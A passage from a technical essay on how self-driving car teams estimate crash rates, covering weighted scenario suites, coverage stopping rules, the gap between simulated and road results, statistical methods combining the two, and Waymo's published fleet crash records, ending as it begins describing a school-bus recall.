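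If a search finds no crashes, the team learns only that this search found none with these settings. The zero-event rule has no equivalent here, because the runs aren't a random sample of anything the vehicle will encounter. O'Kelly and colleagues add that a search for any crash at all doesn't show how likely the crash is, which engineers need to know when they decide what to fix first. The team can estimate how likely crashes are by using the failures it has found to design a test distribution for importance sampling.

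### From a scenario suite to a crash rate

A suite of selected scenarios doesn't give a crash rate either until the team weights each group's failure probability by its share of driving. In an invented example with three groups:

| Group | Share of situations | Failures per million in the group | Contribution per million overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Merging in heavy traffic | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9 |
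| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

The total is about 12 failures per million situations, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The unweighted average of the three groups is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 30 times as high, because it gives situations with hidden pedestrians a third of the weight, far more than their share of driving.

If the suite has 100 scenarios from each group, this policy passes all 300 about 90% of the time. With 95% confidence, a clean result rules out only overall failure rates above about 2.7%, which is more than 2,000 times the policy's actual rate. The suite is far too small to measure crashes this rare, and readers can't tell that from a "100% pass rate" alone.

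With enough runs, sorting scenarios into groups is an efficient way to measure the rate. Plain simulation would need 8.5 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the team divides the runs equally among the three groups and weights each group's result by its share, 2.1 million runs are enough.

The estimated rate is accurate only if the shares are. If the pedestrian group is actually 3% of driving and ordinary traffic 88%, the rate rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with no change in the policy. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) describes how the Dutch research organization TNO measures such shares from recorded driving. Its recordings of more than 110,000 km on European highways contain 6,316 cut-ins, or one every 17 km, so the share of cut-ins is well known. A situation that occurs once per 100,000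 km would appear about once in that data. If a situation appears only once, its true frequency could be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed frequency to more than five times as high. The rarest groups often contribute most of the risk and have the least certain shares.

The groups also have to cover the whole operational design domain. Op den Camp and colleagues note that if groups overlap, the sum counts some risk twice and is an upper bound on the total risk. They warn against testing only situations that people consider critical, because a situation that is routine for one system can be dangerous for another. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

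Topan, Anand and colleagues at NVIDIA, a chip maker that sells simulation tools, describe a legitimate shortcut in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. Their example sets a limit of one serious conflict at intersections per 20,000 hours of driving. The zero-event rule requires about 60,000 hours of recorded driving, but the team needs to simulate only the intersections from those hours. The claim still covers all 60,000 hours, provided the recordings match how customers will drive. The framework also adds altered recordings to represent rare situations. A team would have to weight the results from these recordings or report them separately to keep them from distorting the conflict rate.

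### Coverage as a stopping rule

Many teams stop testing when they reach a target for coverage, the proportion of a defined set of situations that the tests have included. A team might require every scenario type in its catalog to appear in every speed range and every kind of weather. But ten parameters with ten ranges each make ten billion combinations, and how finely to divide each parameter is an arbitrary choice.

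Liu and colleagues' framework includes a coverage test that stops at a stated confidence level. In the cut-in test, each case has a starting distance and a relative speed. If the policy passes a case, they assume that it will probably also pass similar ones, and they count both towards the confidence level. They use a narrower range of similar cases when the case is more dangerous. They exclude trivial cases and those in which nobody could avoid a collision. Autoware.Universe passed for 6 of the 14 driving skills tested.

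That confidence has a different meaning from the 95% in the zero-event rule. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the confidence depends on an assumption the test doesn't check. A neural network may pass at a distance of 20 meters and fail at 21. The calculation also gives more weight to easy cases than to hard ones, regardless of how often either occurs on the road. Its result can support a claim that the policy has a certain skill, but it doesn't give a crash rate.

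#### Which kind of testing removes more risk

Teams also use scenarios to find and repair faults. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues show that whether tests of difficult situations do this better than ordinary driving depends on where the faults are. They adapt a model from software testing in which a fault is a "failure region", a set of situations in which the system fails. The model assumes that if a test falls in the region, the engineers remove the fault completely and add no new one.

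Suppose a fault causes failure in a share q of all situations in real driving. After t random tests, the expected remaining failure probability is

q × (1 − q)^t

In scenario-based testing, the team runs tᵢ tests of scenario type i, each of which has a probability dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected remainder is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Suppose a driving policy has two faults and the budget allows 10,000 tests. The scenario-based team runs 100 tests of each of the 100 scenario types in its catalog. The first fault makes the policy fail 5% of the time in a scenario type that makes up 0.01% of driving. The second makes it fail 0.1% of the time in a type that makes up 20% of driving.

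| | Random driving | Equal tests of each scenario type |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the rare-situation fault | 5% | 99% |
| Chance of finding the common-situation fault | 86% | 10% |
| Average number of faults found | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Expected failures per million situations afterward | 32 | 181 |

The scenario tests find more faults on average but leave almost six times as much risk, because they usually miss the fault that adds more risk. If the policy had only the first fault, the scenario tests would be much better. Neither method is always better, so a team that doesn't know where its policy's faults are has reason to split its budget between the two methods.

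Zhao and colleagues illustrate the point with a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems. More than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once every 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing many of these may improve reliability less than removing a single five-year bug. But in a fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock, a 5,000-year fault would cause two failures a year, and a five-year fault would cause 2,000. If those two failures are likely to be fatal, the rare fault is worth finding too.

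The number of faults found is therefore a poor stopping rule, and so is the percentage of the catalog tested. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept.

#### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, doubts that anyone can currently justify such a decision. 肖 (2026) reports his argument in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (a conversation with Sifakis), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. To show that tests included every possible dangerous situation, engineers need a theory of coverage. Sifakis says this theory is mature for conventional software, but nobody has developed one for self-driving vehicles. Without it, he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He also dismisses an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles. He considers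 simulated miles meaningless unless the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

Sifakis estimates that driving consists of about 15 maneuvers. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they then have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen maneuvers make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, even without variations in speed or weather. Sifakis is chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation center of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that is building its robotaxi program on this kind of separate verification. He therefore has an interest in the approach, though that doesn't affect the logic of the objection.

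A claim about a failure rate doesn't require a complete list of dangers. A pollster can estimate an election result without listing every type of voter, as long as the sample is random. Similarly, a random sample of real driving includes unlisted dangers about as often as they occur, and the zero-event rule bounds the average rate over all of them. Coverage doesn't provide such a bound even for conventional software, a problem Zhao and colleagues call well known.

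A team can also estimate how much of driving its catalog leaves out. By the Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next situation is of a type never seen before is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of situations recorded. If a team has recorded a million situations at random and 20 types appear only once, that chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If a policy failed in every situation of an unseen type, its failure rate would rise by that amount, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the three-group example. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides situations into types, so the team should fix the definitions before counting.

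The reply is much weaker for simulated traffic, because even 10 billion miles can't include a danger that the simulator never generates. Sifakis is therefore right to demand a connection to real driving. A team can partly meet that demand by using randomly recorded road driving to estimate how often each situation occurs and to set an allowance for unlisted ones. It can then require a minimum number of tests in every known group and stop testing only when the upper bound on the weighted failure rate, including that allowance, is below the team's limit.

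## Comparing the simulator with the road

Long test runs, importance sampling and weighted scenario groups all make a simulated failure rate more precise. But the team needs the failure rate on the road, which can differ from the simulated rate because the same situation may end differently in the simulator than in reality. Researchers call this difference the reality gap.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors caused by differences between the simulator and the road. False confidence occurs when the simulator is easier than the road, so a policy passes a test that it would fail in reality. This can put a dangerous car on the street. A false alarm occurs when a policy fails in the simulator but would have coped on the road, which wastes engineers' time.

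### From a simulated rate to a road rate

Suppose the team knew how often each error occurs. Let s be the share of road crashes that the simulator also produces, and a the share of simulated crashes that would also happen on the road. Then

road crash rate = simulated crash rate × a / s

If a is the share of simulated crashes that would also happen on the road, and s is the share of road crashes that the simulator reproduces, then the road crash rate is the simulated rate times a/s. For example, if the simulator misses two in three road crashes and produces no false ones, a is 1 and s is 1/3. A policy that has one injury crash per million simulated miles would then have three per million on the road.

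The team has to divide its simulated limit by the correction factor a/s. With a factor of three, the limit of one injury crash per million road miles becomes one per 3 million simulated miles. The zero-event distance rises from 3.0 to 9.0 million miles, and the number of crashes allowed in 100 million simulated miles falls from 83 to 23. If the team keeps the original limit, a policy with 0.5 crashes per million simulated miles passes almost every time, although it has 1.5 per million on the road.

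The two errors can also cancel out. If a and s are both 1/3, the simulated crash rate equals the road rate, even though two thirds of the simulated crashes are artifacts and two thirds of the real ones never appear in simulation. The errors stop canceling out once engineers start fixing the simulated crashes. If they eliminate all of them, the simulated rate falls to zero, but the road rate falls by only a third. A correction factor measured before the repairs therefore no longer applies afterward.

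### Where the errors arise

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test setup into six components. Each can make the simulated test too easy or too hard, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Component | Too easy, causing false confidence | Too hard, causing false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: road and weather | Lane markings are always fresh | A map error puts a curb in the lane |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers always make room | Replayed cars never brake for the policy |
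| Sensing | Pedestrians always stand out clearly | Artificial images confuse the policy |
| Localization | The policy knows its exact position | Position errors are larger than in reality |
| Vehicle dynamics | The brakes respond instantly | Tire grip is set too low |
| Computing | The software reacts without delay | The test computer is slower than the car's |

A small error in a simulator can matter more than a conspicuous one. Suppose the simulator leaves out a tenth of a second of computing delay. At 30 mph, the real car travels another 1.3 meters before it brakes, so it hits a pedestrian when the simulated car would have stopped one meter short. By contrast, images that look obviously artificial may have no effect on the driving.

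Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies published since 2018 and found that 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and the road, and 94% report some form of validation or measurement. Most of that validation covers only one of the four families into which the reviewers sorted the metrics: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported metrics from two or more families, nine from three or more, and three from all four. Sensor metrics appeared in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34, of which just eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. A study may show that a simulated laser scan closely resembles a real one without testing whether the driving policy brakes at the same moment in both cases.

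Localization has also received much less attention than sensing. Sensing alone was the subject of 84 studies. No study named localization as the part of the gap it addressed, although seven examined how well a car estimates its position.

The review does not report how often simulated and physical tests give the same pass-or-fail result, which would be the most useful number for setting a release threshold. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical tests, report all four combinations of pass and fail, and treat cases near the pass mark separately.

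### What paired experiments have found

In a paired experiment, researchers run the same test in a simulator and with a real car, then compare the results. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a Lincoln MKZ that ran the open-source driving system Apollo at a test site in Concord, California. They built the simulated copy of the site from laser scans and photographs.

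In their scenario, the car turned right while a pedestrian started across the road, hesitated and walked on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far he got before hesitating and how long he hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the car's center came within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian's center. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. They picked seven cases for the track (two unsafe, three marginally safe and two clearly safe) and ran them 23 times with a dummy on a motorized platform.

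| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. In the second row's unsafe run, a marginal case, the car came within 1.94 meters, compared with 5.85 in the simulator. The minimum distance in five track runs of another case ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 meters, so a single physical run isn't a reliable reference either.

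The track tests confirmed 14 of 15 simulated passes, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the simulator rarely passes unsafe runs. Even if the 15 runs were independent, up to 28% of simulated passes could be unsafe at 95% confidence. Passes also far outnumber failures, by roughly 1,268 to 26. If five eighths of the failures are dangerous on the track, that makes about 16 dangerous cases. If one in 100 passes is also dangerous, that adds about 13. The simulator would then miss 45% of the dangerous cases even though 99% of its passes were safe on the track.

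Fremont and colleagues tried to separate the simulator's errors from the difficulty of staging the test. They measured the timing of several track runs and fed it back into the simulator. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately. Five repeats of the same simulation also differed, though by less. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to Apollo's planning, which alternated between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and passing in front of it. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

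Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran many more pairs, but with a small model car on an 11-meter indoor track. They built a simulated copy of the track and tested three kinds of lane-keeping network, all of which could drive 50 laps without leaving the road. The researchers then distorted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. This gave 285 one-lap tests on each track.

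The simulated car completed 88 of these laps without leaving the road, and the physical car completed 79. Their results for each type of distortion are further apart than these totals.

| Distortion | Tests | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 18 | 7 |
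| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |

Based on the counts for each network and type of distortion, at least 21 tests that passed in simulation must have failed on the real track, and at least 12 that failed in simulation must have passed on the track. These disagreements mostly cancel out in the totals. Failures were also more serious on the track, where the physical car left the road without recovering in 191 tests, compared with 152 in simulation.

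The difference reversed when the researchers used adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to mislead a network. The simulated car completed 4 of 36 laps cleanly, while the physical car completed 14. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images weakens the attack. A single correction factor can't fit both results, because the simulator was slightly too easy for ordinary distortions and much too hard for attacks. A team that needs a factor would need to estimate one for each group of situations.

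A serious limitation of the experiment is that the researchers trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks and not from the simulator. The top speed was also only 3 mph. Still, the results should worry anyone who validates a simulator with a single metric, because the car's position in the lane differed between the two environments by a statistically significant amount, while the steering angles did not.

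An easier check is to repeat a failure in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that searches in one simulator generally produced more failures than searches that combined simulators, but many of the single-simulator failures were invalid. Combining simulators can therefore reduce false alarms. It gives less protection against false confidence, because two simulators that leave out the same hazard will both miss the failures it causes on the road.

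### Comparing failure rates

If a team can't repeat each simulated test physically, it can compare the overall failure rates. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets it if the failure rate estimated from simulation is close enough to the one estimated from the road:

Pr(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

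Here ε is the tolerance and α is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The difference between the simulated and road estimates has three parts: chance error in the simulated sample, chance error in the road sample, and the simulator's bias. Running more tests reduces the chance errors but not the bias.

In their example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 0.02 and α is 5%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25%. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of

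√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

A normal distribution with this center and width has 83% of its area within two percentage points of zero. The criterion requires 95%, so the simulator fails.

| Simulator | Near misses in simulation | Rate | Probability of being within the tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% | Fail |
| Original, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% | Fail |
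| Improved | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | 95.1% | Pass |

Most of the gain in the second row comes from the rate happening to move closer to 3.4%, not from the extra simulation. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only from 83% to 84%, and unlimited simulation would have raised it only to 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The pass in the third row would have been a fail with 57 near misses instead of 58.

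The tolerance is also generous. At 0.02, it is 59% of the measured road rate. A simulator with a near-miss rate of 1.4% would be at the limit of the tolerance while missing nearly three in five near misses, and its rate would have to be multiplied by 2.4 to match the road rate.

After the simulator passes, Zhao and colleagues run 50,000 simulated scenarios and count 1,415 near misses. The 95% interval for the near-miss rate in the simulator is 2.7% to 3.0%. Widening it by the tolerance at both ends gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the road. The original 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so at this tolerance the simulated scenarios add nothing to what the team knows about the road.

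The method doesn't work for crashes. If a policy crashes in one scenario out of a million, 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones will almost certainly include no crashes. Both estimates are then zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the simulator passes. A simulator in which cars can't collide would pass too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation doesn't work for rare failures, and that a small road sample may agree with a simulator that happens to have a similar inaccuracy. They say the team also needs evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it, but they leave the method for combining this evidence to future work.

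The criterion also applies the same tolerance whether the simulated rate is above or below the road rate, although Zhao and colleagues consider missed hazards far worse than false alarms. A team could correct for this by setting a tighter tolerance when the simulated rate is lower.

### Is validating the simulator as hard as validating the policy?

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. To check a simulator's crash rate, developers have to know the policy's crash rate on the road. By RAND's formula, measuring a rate of one injury crash per million miles to within 20% takes about 96 million road miles. By then, developers have measured the policy's safety directly and no longer need the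 simulator for that purpose.

Their second point is that a simulator that predicts one policy's crash rate perfectly can still be wrong about the next. Suppose the team trains a new policy that occasionally makes an odd movement. Human drivers misread it and crash, but simulated drivers don't. To catch such failures, the team would have to repeat the 96 million miles for every candidate.

The argument is sound if the only way to validate a simulator is to compare crash rates. One reply is to validate its components separately, because data on those is plentiful. A car brakes many times on every trip, so engineers can compare real and simulated stopping distances thousands of times without a crash. Some of this evidence carries over to the next policy, since retraining doesn't change the tires or the laser scanner. Evidence about other people's reactions carries over less well, because those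 reactions depend on what the policy does.

However, accurate components don't guarantee an accurate whole. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to timing, errors that occur together, and feedback between components. Suppose the real software misses a pedestrian in 1% of camera frames, and the simulated sensor does too. If the simulator draws each miss independently, the chance of missing ten given frames in a row is one in 10²⁰. If real misses come in runs of ten, then at ten frames per second the car loses the pedestrian for a full second about once every 100 seconds that he is in view. This is the kind of failure that preceded the collision in Concord, and the simulator would almost never produce it.

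Component checks are also harder for policies that go directly from sensor data to steering, because engineers may have no intermediate outputs to compare. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that real and artificial images can look alike to people but produce different responses inside a network. The team therefore needs some tests of the complete car as well as component tests.

### Combining a few road tests with many simulated ones

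Another reply to the Mobileye argument is that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate if the team can measure its error. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique for improving an estimate using a related quantity that is easier to measure.

The team runs n tests on the road and repeats each in the simulator, which gives a road result F and a simulated result G for each pair. It then runs k further tests in simulation only. The estimate of the average road result is

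(average of F − βG over the n pairs) + β × (average of G over the k simulated tests)

where β is a weight that depends on how closely the results move together. The second term is the simulator's prediction, and the first corrects it by the error found in the pairs. If the simulator always places other cars two meters too close, that error enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels out. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

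(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the road and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance is Var(F)/n. A perfect correlation and a very large number of simulated tests would bring it close to zero, while a correlation of zero would save nothing.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tried this with the company's internal simulator, which reconstructs recorded drives. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, using 138 paired drives and 781 more in simulation. The correlation between the road and simulated distances was 0.995, and the simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without them, the same precision would have taken 807 road drives, nearly six times as many. For the same distance on curved roads, the reduction was 69.5%.

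The technique also works between two kinds of simulation. Luo and colleagues used replay tests to estimate a closed-loop result for one group of scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, and needed 350 closed-loop tests instead of 715.

The savings disappeared when the simulator was a poor predictor. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and the simulated tests reduced the variance by less than 1%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. According to their formula, 145 pairs would now be as good as 200 real tests, but training used another 50, so the total saving is about five tests.

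Prediction-powered inference, a related method, uses a model's predictions in place of simulated results. A driving team could use software to label near misses in all its recordings, have people check a random sample, and use the software's average error in that sample to correct the total.

#### Why the savings shrink for crashes

Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that an average may not capture the rare cases that matter most for safety. A crash rate is technically an average too, in which each drive counts as one if it ends in a crash and zero otherwise. For rare crashes, the squared correlation between the road and simulated results is approximately

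ρ² ≈ s × a

with s and a as defined at the start of the section. If the simulator misses two crashes in three and produces no false ones, ρ² is 1/3, so even unlimited simulation saves at most a third of the road driving. Measuring a rate of one per million to within 20% would take 64 million road miles instead of 96 million. If s and a were both 0.9, it would take about 18 million.

These figures hold only if the paired road drives include some crashes. If they don't, every F is zero, so the estimates of β and the crash rate are also zero, whatever happened in the simulator. The method can still help a team measure near misses or following distances on the road, but it can't give a useful estimate of the crash rate when the paired drives include no crashes.

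Luo and colleagues also assume that the road and simulated drives are random samples from the same mix of situations. Teams often collect road data where they expect trouble, so they would have to reweight those drives first. The pairs apply to only one version of the policy.

#### Estimating the correction factor

A team that operates a fleet can estimate s from past crashes. Suppose it has records of 30 injury crashes. Engineers rebuild each situation in the simulator, run the software version that crashed, and find that it crashes again in 10 of them. The estimate of s is 1/3, but with so few crashes the 95% lower bound is about 0.19. If the team assumes no false alarms and sets a to 1, the estimate gives a correction factor of 3, but the factor could be as high as 5.2.

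Using the cautious figure, the team would need 15.5 million simulated miles without an injury crash to support a limit of one per million miles on the road. The factor and the test each have a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. The claim assumes that the simulator misses the new candidate's crashes no more often than it missed those of earlier versions.

The engineers have to rebuild each situation from the recorded data before they see how the simulated drive ends. If they keep adjusting the road friction or the pedestrian's timing until the car crashes, they will reproduce all 30 crashes and conclude that the simulator misses nothing.

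## What happened after release: fleet crash records and failures the tests missed

A large driverless fleet drives enough miles that its injury-crash rate can be measured without a simulator or a correction factor. Among American operators, only Waymo publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate this rate. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

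### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 against 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
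| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 against 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 against 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals come from the Poisson formula and treat the human rate as exact, so they account only for chance variation. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would meet the illustrative limit of one per million from the earlier sections, while human drivers on the same streets would far exceed it.

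The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers kept only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and weighted each part of a city by its share of Waymo's driving. This brings the benchmark closer to the fleet's operational profile. Location makes a large difference, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers couldn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

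They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record includes every crash involving one of its cars, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look nearly 1.8 times as bad as it is.

Another adjustment favors Waymo. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo did not make this adjustment for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes.

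The serious-injury figure is the least certain of the three. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report. The count of three serious crashes could therefore rise, although even six would still be a 90% reduction.

The benefit also varies by crash type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%.

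All these figures pool every version of the software since driverless service began. In its first 71.1 million miles, the fleet was in 34 airbag crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. The totals imply about 46 more over the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Some of that drop may come from changes in where the cars drive or in Waymo's methods, but it is too large to be chance. Pooling could hide a rise in the crash rate just as easily. Waymo says splitting the record would weaken the statistics. That was a good reason when the fleet was small, but the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At the current crash rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes in that distance, enough to estimate each quarter's rate to within about a third.

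### Other counts of the same fleet

Waymo's researchers produced most of the earlier comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles and found significantly fewer police-reported crashes and injury crashes. They reached no conclusion about crashes with any property damage because they couldn't construct a human benchmark that included equally minor scrapes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the same group's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, found 79% fewer injury crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

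The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description in each crash report that companies had to file with the federal government. They started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept 736 after removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which a person was driving. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's branding on the vehicle.

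They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo had driven 50 million miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 incidents per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The study's counts show that this result depends on which incidents are included.

| Waymo incidents included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
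|---|---|---|---|
| Only those rated "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Those rated "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All driverless crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. But it shows how critics and supporters can draw opposite conclusions from the same federal data. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row to be cautious, since it counts doubtful cases against Waymo.

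They matched the benchmark less closely than Waymo did. They used whole urban areas and pooled the four cities, although human drivers and Waymo's cars split their miles among those cities differently. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes little, lowering the benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The size of the improvement in San Francisco depends on the benchmark. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the two benchmarks for injury crashes nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is about 4.6 per million miles and the institute's is 1.3. The fleet's current rate of 0.67 would be 47% below the institute's figure for human drivers, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction. The institute's figure is probably too low, because its area includes Oakland and other surroundings, while Waymo's cars drove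 mostly in the denser city during the study.

Part of the reduction in injuries also comes from having fewer people in the cars rather than from safer driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Crashes caused only property damage for 81% of the empty cars, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injury crashes.

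### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time, so the clean record was weak evidence.

Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet could have had at most one fatal crash over that distance. Even a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would meet that condition only about two times in three. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a difference in deaths, and it includes deaths in the serious-injury category without giving a separate count.

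The severity of the injury crashes offers some indirect evidence. Three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes (1.6%) were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though "unknown" cases might reduce it. This is encouraging about severity in general, but the record could still be missing a fault that causes few crashes, most of them fatal.

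### Forecasts and results

None of these comparisons shows whether simulation predicted the result. Waymo describes the road record as an after-the-fact check on its release process. Its safety page doesn't compare any crash rate forecast made before a release with the rate that followed. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders couldn't check any crash rate forecasts they made.

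Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo (2023) cited these results alongside the record of its first million driverless miles, which included two collisions that a human driver would typically have reported. The reconstructions help show how the software would handle the kinds of crashes people have, but not how often it would cause crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

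A useful forecast would be simple to publish. Suppose a company predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles for a new version, which then drives 20 million miles. If the prediction is right, the fleet should have about 10 injury crashes, almost certainly between 4 and 17. If it has 25, the simulator understated the rate by a factor of about 2.5, and the company can correct the next forecast. After a dozen releases, readers could judge how well that company's simulations predict injury crashes.

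### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat it as obstructing the bus and make it drive on. These features were old, but they became dangerous only after the August 20 software release improved how the cars predict what other road users will do.

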